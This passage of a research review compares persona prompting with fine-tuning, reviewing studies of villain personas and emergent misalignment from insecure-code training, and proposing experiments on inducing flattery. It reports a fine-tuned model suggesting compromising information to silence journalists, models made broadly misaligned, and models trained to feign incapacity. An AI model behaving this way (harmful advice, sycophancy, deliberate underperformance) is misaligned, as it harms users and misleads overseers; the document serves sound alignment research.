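The first four versions all identified themselves as Voldemort or Tom Riddle, his original name. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with biographical examples refused, while the ordinary fine-tuned one suggested finding compromising information about them. For both Voldemort and Stalin, the system prompt had at least as much effect as ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, though fine-tuning had more effect on a few measures of values.

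Much of the prompt's effect on values came from an instruction to answer all later questions in character. When the prompt gave only the character's name, value drift was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Rewordings that kept an instruction to stay in character produced value drift between 0.56 and 0.66, similar to the original prompt. A request to step out of the role conflicts with this instruction, so a model that prioritizes the system prompt over the user will score highly for depth, even if it would drop the character once the prompt was removed.

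The result also depended on the model. With the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 for depth as Voldemort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training makes Claude resist such prompts. They fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, so the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning covers only one model and two characters.

Some measures were also sensitive to wording. When asked about the model's relationship to the assistant, the fine-tuned version that needed a tag scored 0.80 if the question was leading and zero if it was open. The main scores use the open versions.

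A model can also adopt an identity firmly without changing its values. As we would expect, playing Marie Curie didn't make a model more harmful. A persona called Spiral, which a short seed prompt evokes in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for depth, but the model still refused all 40 harmful requests.

### Asking a character to stop

Maiya and colleagues found prompted characters to be fragile, which led one reader to doubt the result for system prompts. The researchers had models answer 500 questions in character, then answer them again with an added instruction to drop any role-play. One version of the instruction told the model to respond in a way that felt true to its "real identity". A classifier then tried to identify which of the 11 personas each answer came from. Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. On average, the classifier identified the personas of character-trained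 models more reliably than those of prompted or steered models.

For a trained model, though, the instruction to stop acting is ambiguous. If training has made sarcasm the default, the model can obey by staying sarcastic, whereas a prompted model must disregard its system prompt to obey. The test therefore measures what a model returns to when a user asks it to stop acting. *Personascope* largely measures whether the system prompt takes priority over such a request. Model size may also matter, since Maiya's models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters and larger models may follow system prompts more consistently.

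In a second test, the character's depth varied between stages of the same training procedure. The original model gave an ordinary answer, and a trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many answers it identifies and how often it is right, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only to imitate a prompted teacher, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models also trained on their own reflections and conversations.

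Character training also changed which traits the models chose to adopt. The researchers offered a model two traits, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had a judge identify its choice from the answer. After training with a loving persona, models chose gentle traits more often and traits such as arrogance less often, although the constitution described only desired behaviour. The average rank correlation between the three base models' preferences rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

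Trained character was weaker outside chat. When other researchers used the published models as agents that could call tools and send emails, the classifier's F1 score fell from between 0.86 and 0.94 in chat to between 0.29 and 0.55 on the emails, still well above the chance level of about 0.09. Part of the drop may come from the classifier, which was trained on chat answers. Sarcasm may also be less appropriate in an email written on someone's behalf. The researchers didn't test prompted characters on the same tasks, so prompted character might have weakened just as much.

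### When training damages the ability to play a role

Training can change a model deeply without giving it a new character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful training also damages the mechanisms a model uses to play any character. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and trained matching controls on secure code. They then prompted each model to answer 30 moral questions, on a scale from 0 to 5, as 100 different people, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants.

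After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme ratings much more often. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19 to 73 per cent, whereas it rose to 48 per cent after training on secure code. The models also answered less consistently when they repeated a question in the same role. Their consistency score fell by 75 per cent on average, compared with 60 per cent in the controls, so most of this loss came from fine-tuning in general. None of the four models showed a detectable loss of general knowledge.

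Prompting for a toxic character did not reproduce the change produced by training. Such prompts lowered the ratings that the original models gave to care and fairness, while the models trained on insecure code mostly rated all the moral values highly when they were not playing a role. This counts against the idea that training only selected one of the villains the researchers prompted for, though it might have selected a different one.

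Costa and Vicente also looked for damage inside Qwen3 235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 persona prompts and calculated how many directions the differences between personas effectively occupied:

PR = (Σ *λᵢ*)² / Σ *λᵢ*²

Here *λᵢ* is the variance along direction *i*. PR would be 10 if the personas varied equally along ten directions, and 1 if they varied along only one. In the last layer, PR fell by 10.5 per cent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than in the secure control. Averaged over all layers, the difference from the control was only about half a percentage point.

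This is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run of each kind, and both trained versions of Qwen3 became much less coherent on open questions. The results for GPT-4o are more convincing because that model remained coherent.

Such damage could partly explain why Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned models stood by false statements about geography as well as about atrocities. The models must have kept some distinction between truth and falsehood, because retrained probes still separated the two very well. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could shift towards a darker character while also becoming worse at distinguishing characters.

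### Roles and defaults

A persona prompt may add a role to the model's default character, while training can change the default itself. This would explain many of these results. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives some support to the claim about prompts. It used sparse autoencoders to compare prompted personas with the default assistant in Gemma and Llama. The personas shared features with the assistant but became more distinct from it across the layers, as the model added content specific to the character. The assistant could also be brought back within a persona the model had already adopted.

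The same idea could explain why SFT and character training differ so much. Sturgeon's SFT models apparently learned their answers under the persona's system prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that what a model learns under a prompt far from the default tends to stay tied to that prompt, so training on Darwin's answers may have left the default mostly unchanged. Character training gives the student no such prompt, so it has to change the default.

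This account is compatible with a single mechanism, since a prompt and training could both set the same variable for who is speaking. However, that variable alone would not explain why character training and emergent misalignment also changed what the model represented as true. The conversation about chakras produced such a change without altering any weights, so training is not necessary for it.

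## Experiments that could separate the possibilities

No study described so far has used both prompting and training to produce the same trait in the same model and measured the trait's strength, internal causes and side effects in each case. Researchers could do this with flattery, meaning undeserved praise for a piece of work. Refusals complicated some of the experiments with harmful examples, but flattery is mild enough that models should rarely refuse.

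The experiments below could all use the same 2,000 requests for feedback on mediocre poems, business plans and short programs, each with one flattering answer and one frank answer written by people. Researchers would set aside 500 requests for testing and use a judge model to decide whether each of the tested model's answers is flattering. Olmo 3 7B would be a suitable model to test because its developers have released a copy from each stage of its training.

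### A grid of training and examples

The first experiment varies training and prompting together. The researchers fine-tune the model on flattering answers and save a copy after 100 and 200 steps. They then test the original model and both copies with 0, 4 and 16 flattering examples in the prompt. The test requests are the same throughout, and the prompts and the training set draw on the same pool of examples. The researchers fit the results to this equation:

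logit *p* = *b* + β*T* + γ*C* + δ*TC*

Here *p* is the probability of a flattering answer, and logit *p* is its log-odds. *T* is the amount of training, in hundreds of steps. *C* is the evidence from the examples, which we can let equal half the square root of their number because each extra example usually adds less than the one before. Then 4 examples count as 1, and 16 count as 2. The interaction, δ, is how much training changes the effect of the examples.

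If *b* is −3, β is 1 and γ is 1.5, the model flatters in these percentages of its answers:

| Training steps | No examples, any δ | 4 examples, δ = 0 | 16 examples, δ = 0 | 16 examples, δ = −0.5 | 16 examples, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 37.8 | 73.1 | 50.0 | 88.1 |
| 200 | 26.9 | 62.2 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 98.2 |

When δ is 0, four examples add 1.5 to the log-odds regardless of how long the model has been trained. But in percentage points they add about 14 before training and 35 after 200 steps, so someone looking only at percentages might conclude that training had made the model more responsive to examples. When δ is −0.5, training makes no difference once the prompt contains 16 examples. When δ is 0.5, 200 steps of training add twice as much to the log-odds with 16 examples as with none.

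Rates near 0 or 100 per cent are little use for estimating δ. The log-odds of a rate of zero are infinite. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid infinite values in their probit fits by replacing *k* flattering answers out of *n* with (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), but the result then depends on the size of the test. With this correction, the log-odds for no flattering answers are −6.9 if there were 500 requests and −5.3 if there were 100. One flattering answer in 500 instead of none raises the log-odds by 1.1, while one more at a rate of 50 per cent raises them by only 0.008. Four of the six acceptance rates for harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues reported are 0 or 100 per cent, so they have this problem.

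Errors by the judge make the problem worse. If it mistakes 2 per cent of frank answers for flattery, a prompt that raises the true log-odds from −6 to −4.5 will appear to raise them by only 0.3. If the same prompt has its full effect of 1.5 after training, the researchers will find a positive interaction that doesn't exist. They could avoid this by choosing amounts of training and numbers of examples that keep most rates between 5 and 95 per cent. They could also ask for a one-word verdict on each poem and read the probability of "yes" directly, as Bigelow and colleagues did with their persona statements.

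The selection view predicts a δ close to 0, because on that view training changes the starting odds and examples add evidence. If reading examples is equivalent to training on them, δ should probably be negative, since gradient descent changes a model less once it already fits the examples. The view that training decides what prompts can do allows δ to be positive or negative, depending on how the training was done. The view that prompting and fine-tuning are different kinds of learning makes no clear prediction.

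A δ of 0 would not show that prompting and training share a mechanism. Compare a model with one internal variable for flattery, *z*, and a model with two, *u* and *v*:

One variable: *z* = β*T* + γ*C*, and logit *p* = *b* + *z*

Two variables: *u* = β*T*, *v* = γ*C*, and logit *p* = *b* + *u* + *v*

Both give the same grid. The second is quite plausible in a language model, because the log-odds of one next word over another are a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector. Two unrelated computations can each contribute to that sum without affecting each other. A negative δ doesn't settle the question either, because it could come from one variable that has reached its maximum or from two paths that can each produce flattery alone.

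The grid does make a better test possible. With the numbers above, 300 steps of training alone and 16 examples alone would both produce flattery half the time. If both act on one variable, that variable should have the same value in the two cases. Researchers could estimate this value with the method in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, expressing an activation as a weighted mixture of persona vectors and tracking the weights as examples accumulate. They would have to fit the mixture on prompts outside the grid.

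Two features of the data could create a false interaction. If a third of the poems are so bad that the model never praises them, the overall rate of praise can't exceed 67 per cent, and δ will look negative. Giving each request its own value of *b* largely solves this. Training steps also have unequal effects, so it is safer to give each saved copy its own coefficient and check whether the curves for different copies are parallel in log-odds.

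Nobody seems to have published a joint fit of this kind for training and context, though Bigelow and colleagues fitted one for steering and context. The closest experiment with training is in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, where Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave contrary examples to successive copies of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. They list the joint fit as a next step. Their existing data would not be enough for it, because the last copy adopted the persona 99 per cent of the time, and at that rate the log-odds estimated from about 100 answers have a standard error of about 1.

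### Blocking a cause found in prompts

To find out whether the variable is the same, researchers can look for the cause of flattery using prompts alone and then block it in a trained model. They build a persona vector for flattery from the original model's activations just before the answer begins, and scale it to a length of 1. They then remove this direction, *v*, from every activation *h* in the trained model, which has no prompt:

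*h* → *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed the direction at all 80 layers of its model, because later layers can restore a direction removed at only one.

Blocking the direction might reduce flattery in any model, trained or not. The researchers should therefore block it in the original model too, and calculate how much of training's effect disappears. If *L* is the log-odds of flattery, then:

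share removed = 1 − [*L*(trained, blocked) − *L*(original, blocked)] / [*L*(trained) − *L*(original)]

For example, suppose training raises the log-odds from −3 to 1, an effect of 4. If blocking the direction puts the original model at −3.5 and the trained model at −1.5, the effect falls to 2, so blocking removes 50 per cent of it.

We can interpret this figure only by comparing it with the shares removed by blocking a random direction and a direction from training. We find the direction from training by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's on the same text. Suppose the random direction removes 5 per cent, the direction from training 60 per cent, and the direction from prompts 50 per cent. After subtracting the random direction's share from both, the direction from prompts has (50 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 82 per cent, of the effect of the direction from training.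 If the direction from training removed only 10 per cent, the experiment would have little power to detect a shared cause.

The researchers then reverse the roles, blocking the direction from training in a model prompted to flatter. The selection view predicts that blocking will remove a large share of the flattery in both cases. If prompting and fine-tuning work differently, blocking each direction should mostly reduce the flattery produced by its own method. One block could also work better than the other. Training might rely on one of several causes that a prompt activates. Blocking that cause would then stop the trained flattery but only weaken the prompted kind.

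*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) shows why the comparison with training's own direction is essential. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction reduced broad misalignment from about 21 to 10 per cent, while removing a random direction left it near 22 per cent. Removing a direction that the researchers had built independently did not reduce it, nor did removing one taken from a different source of misalignment. Because a direction from one source of misalignment can fail to block the effects of another, the failure of a direction from prompts would not prove that prompting works through a different mechanism.

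A random direction is a fair control only if removing it has some effect on the text. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing one changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, while the behaviour under study persisted. The paper also compared answers to the same items with McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose label changed. If blocking turned 60 flattering answers frank and 10 frank answers flattering, the test would give the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance.

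The blocked direction may affect much more than flattery. When *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a set of shared directions, its measure of broad misalignment fell by 0.23, but a comparison measure of expressive behaviour fell by 0.46. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.43), so the removal did not selectively affect misalignment. The flattery experiment should also measure traits such as humour and formality to check whether they change too.

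The choice of prompts also matters. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) built directions from five prompts encouraging each trait and five discouraging it, then rebuilt them from random subsets of three of each. The rebuilt directions detected misalignment about as well on average, but less reliably. Researchers running the flattery test should therefore repeat it with several sets of prompts and report the range of results.

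A direction near the output would also be misleading, because it might represent words such as "wonderful", which any flattering answer is likely to use, whatever led the model to flatter. The experiment should therefore also test whether the direction controls flattery that doesn't need such words, such as giving a weak poem 9 out of 10.

### Swapping activations between models

Blocking a direction shows whether it is necessary. Swapping activations can show whether the value training gives a variable can replace the value a prompt gives it.

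The method, cross-model activation patching, comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The models read sentences such as "The apple is in box F" and later had to complete "Box F contains the". Llama 7B was right 66 per cent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same text and copied the output of selected attention heads from a fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise the original's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's. The paper concludes that fine-tuning improved the information these heads carry but left it in a format the original model could still use.

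For flattery, one of the two models has a prompt and the other has been trained, so their inputs differ in length. The researchers can swap activations only at tokens that both inputs contain, which are the user's request and the answer so far. The test could go like this:

1. Run the original model with a flattery prompt. Suppose the log-odds of flattery are 1.
2. Replace a small part of its activations with the values from a run without the prompt. Suppose the log-odds fall to −2.
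3. Replace the same part with the values from the trained model, which has no prompt. Suppose the log-odds are now 0.4.

The trained values have restored (0.4 + 2)/(1 + 2), or 80 per cent, of what was lost. For comparison, the researchers would repeat step 3 with values from a differently worded flattery prompt, and with values from a model trained for just as long on frank answers. They would also run the test in reverse, using values from a prompt to restore a trained model's flattery.

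The selection view predicts a high share. If the two methods encode flattery differently, the trained values should do little better than those from the model trained on frank answers. A low share could also result from swapping activations at only a few tokens, because attention can bring the flattery instruction back from the prompt at later tokens and make the swap seem to have had no effect.

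Swapping every activation in a layer would prove little, because it would bring across everything that makes the trained model flatter. The researchers have to swap something small, such as a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce an illusion. A swap along direction *v* changes activation *B* so that it matches activation *A* in that direction only:

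*B* → *B* + (*A*·*v* − *B*·*v*)*v*

In a toy example, an activation has just two numbers. It is (2, 0) when the prompt asks for flattery and (0, 0) when it doesn't. No later part of the model uses the first number, but raising the second would cause flattery. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the run with the flattery prompt into the run without it changes (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second number has risen, so the model flatters through a path that was dormant in both original runs.

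Makelov and colleagues found cases of this illusion in GPT-2, inside feedforward networks, where many directions have no effect on the next step. They consider swaps in the main stream of activations between layers less prone to it. One check is to swap only the part of the direction that later steps can use. In the example, that part is the second number, which is the same in both runs, so the swap would have no effect, which would expose the illusion.

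Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects good directions. They use a tiny network that copies its input *x*. Its three internal numbers are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second plus the third. Only the third number carries *x* to the output, so swapping it is correct. If the input is 1 and the swapped value comes from an input of 5, the output becomes 5, as it should. But swapping only the part of this direction that affects the output gives 1.8, so the check would label a correct explanation an illusion. They also regard the evidence from real models as weak. In the relevant GPT-2 experiments, swaps produced the predicted answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although the model solved 91.6 per cent of the problems.

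The reply shows that the check isn't conclusive. But mistaking a dormant path for an active one would still be a serious error here, because the question is whether the prompt and the training use the variable, not whether the model could use it. Researchers can reduce the risk by fixing the direction in advance as a difference of averages, instead of searching for whichever direction makes the swap work. They can also swap the whole component. In the two-number example, this would give (2, 0) and no flattery, which would show that the component doesn't normally cause flattery.

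### Separating the method from the data

A prompt acts through the input and ordinary fine-tuning acts through the weights, but they usually also give the model different information, so comparing them changes two things at once. A prompt might say "Praise the user's work warmly", while the training set consists of hundreds of answers with their own vocabulary, length and quirks.

Adding context distillation separates these differences. The researchers would compare three versions of the model:

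| Version | How it comes to flatter | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Text in the input | The instruction |
| Distilled | Change in the weights | Training to match the prompted model's probabilities |
| Fine-tuned | Change in the weights | Flattering answers written by people |

Researchers would train the distilled and fine-tuned versions on the same requests, with adapters of the same size and a similar search for the best learning rate. They would stop training each version when it flattered as often as the prompted one, then measure activations and side effects in all three.

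If the distilled version resembles the prompted one and the fine-tuned version differs from both, most of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning comes from the data. If the distilled version instead resembles the fine-tuned one and the prompted version differs from both, most of the difference comes from the change in the weights, which would support the view that prompting and fine-tuning are different kinds of learning. If the selection view is right, all three should be alike, as long as the human-written answers suggest the same character as the instruction.

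Mishra and colleagues used a similar design, comparing examples in a prompt, ordinary fine-tuning and training to match the prompted activations, with the same examples for every method. A model trained to match the prompted activations would be a useful fourth version here. If its weights can reproduce those activations but the distilled version works differently from the prompted model, the difference is not due to a limit on what the weights can do.

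The answers used to train the fine-tuned version should not come from a model prompted to flatter, because fine-tuning would then be very close to distillation and the comparison would serve little purpose. The researchers should also check that the distilled model's probabilities match the prompted model's on new requests. Distillation can be incomplete, and the resulting mismatch would look like an effect of changing the weights.

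Researchers could then add the instruction back to the distilled model's prompt and measure its effect again in log-odds. If the instruction increases the log-odds of flattery as much as it did in the original model, the prompt and the distilled change have independent effects. If it adds almost nothing, even though the model could still flatter more, the prompt and the distilled change are redundant.

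### Comparing side effects and forecasting them

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to comparing a wide range of side effects from prompting and training. The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as "I am incapable" or "I am capable". The researchers then gave the models a set of unrelated tasks and a questionnaire about 96 situations, written by clinicians.

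Training made the models choose the trained belief more often on kinds of question that the training data didn't cover. The average increase was 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Training also changed their behaviour. The models trained to seem incapable answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained to seem capable, on factual questions that both versions answered correctly when they had to choose an answer.

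The researchers also tried putting the beliefs in a prompt. The most effective of five prompts shifted the questionnaire answers by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model. Prompts reproduced fine-tuning's effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. In the other two, both competence tasks with Qwen3 8B, only fine-tuning had the effect.

This is good evidence that prompting and training can have similar side effects, but one result suggests that their effects differ. When the researchers controlled for how similar in meaning each questionnaire answer was to the training text, training still had a clear effect specific to the belief, while the effect of a persona description in the prompt almost disappeared. The comparison was also unequal, because the persona description named some of the patterns the questionnaire measured, and the researchers did not match the prompts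 and training for strength.

In an experiment on flattery, researchers would first find a prompt and an amount of training that produce flattery equally often, say in 60 per cent of answers. They would then measure how much each changes about 20 other behaviours, such as agreeing with false claims, giving way under pressure, factual accuracy, warmth and answer length. These changes, in log-odds or standard deviations, would give one profile for the prompt and another for training.

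The correlation between these profiles needs a baseline, because two flattery prompts will not have identical side effects either. If *r* is the correlation between the prompted and trained profiles, *r*ₚ the correlation between two prompts and *r*ₜ the correlation between two training runs, a corrected value is:

*r* / √(*r*ₚ × *r*ₜ)

Correlations of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 give a value of 0.80. The selection view predicts a value near 1. A much lower value would mean that the prompt and the training differ by more than the usual variation within each method.

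Spread from one topic to another would be a poor test for flattery. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to be excessively flattering on legal or medical questions, the models became about equally flattering on finance, security and sport. A line fitted to the other models predicted these rates well for a held-out model, with a median *R*² of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for unsafe advice. A prompt asking for flattery would probably affect all topics equally too, so similar spread would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

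A control model trained on neutral answers is also necessary. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on emotionally neutral replies made three models choose the answer expressing self-worth 14 to 24 points more often. Fine-tuning on any friendly conversation might similarly make a model more generous about poems.

In the most demanding version of this experiment, researchers would use prompts to forecast the effects of training. They would take 40 small datasets that teach different mild habits, put a sample from each in a prompt, record the side effects, and publish these as predictions before training on any of the datasets. The predictions would have to beat a forecast that ignores which dataset was used, because the answers to some test questions change after almost any fine-tuning. If they did, developers could use prompts to preview training whether or not the internal mechanisms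 were identical. If the predictions failed mainly on datasets that teach arbitrary rules, that would support the view that models learn new material differently from prompts than from fine-tuning.

Even accurate forecasts would not establish the internal cause. Unsafe advice spread less when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only a model's later layers, but steering with vectors for unsafe advice showed no such trend and was most effective in the middle layers. So two ways of changing a model can produce the same trait but depend differently on which layers are changed.

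### The same prompts at each stage of training

All the experiments so far start from a finished assistant, whose earlier training has already affected how it responds to prompts. To see what that training contributed, researchers can give the same flattery prompts to the copies of Olmo 3 7B saved after pretraining, SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) ran the same 1,652 situations through these four copies, with three judges, to see how the models' personas changed when giving advice, but it did not test how the copies respond to flattery prompts.

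At each stage, the researchers would measure the log-odds of flattery with and without the prompt. If alignment training only changes the default, the log-odds without the prompt will change from stage to stage, but the prompt will always add about the same amount. If training also determines what prompts can do, the amount the prompt adds will change too. The researchers should test both instructions and examples, because Davidson and colleagues found that alignment training improved the vectors derived from instructions much more than those derived from examples.

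Researchers could also take the direction for flattery from the base model and block it in the model at every later stage of training. If blocking it in the finished assistant still removes most of the effect of a prompt to flatter, and most of the effect of fine-tuning that assistant to flatter, then pretraining probably built the variable that both prompting and fine-tuning use. Of these experiments, this one would give the best evidence for a shared origin.

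The base model has not learned the special format that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Using a plain written dialogue would be fairer to all four copies, though it may make the later ones behave less typically. It is also hard to tell what caused a change between stages, because they differ in data and length as well as method, and each builds on the last. To compare SFT with reinforcement learning properly, researchers would have to train two new copies from the same starting point, using the same requests, until both flattered equally often.

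### Reading the results together

The grid shows how prompting and training combine, and the blocking and swapping experiments show whether they use the same variable. Each of the three relations is possible with or without a shared variable:

| Result | Independent | Complementary | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of examples as training increases, in log-odds | Stays the same | Grows, or affects a part of the behaviour that training doesn't | Shrinks towards zero |
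| Returning a prompt to a model after distilling it into the weights | Adds as much as before | Adds more than before | Adds little |
| Side effects with both in place | The sum of the two profiles | Some that neither produces alone, or some from each that the other lacks | Much the same as with either alone |
| Effect of the same prompt after a stage of training that teaches the trait | Unchanged | Larger | Smaller |
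| Meaning if blocking a direction from either one removes most of the other's effect | Both add to one variable | Training makes the prompt move a shared variable further | One shared variable is already near its limit |
| Meaning if blocking a direction from either one mostly removes only its own effect | Two paths add up near the output | Two paths supply different parts of the behaviour | Two paths can each produce the behaviour alone |
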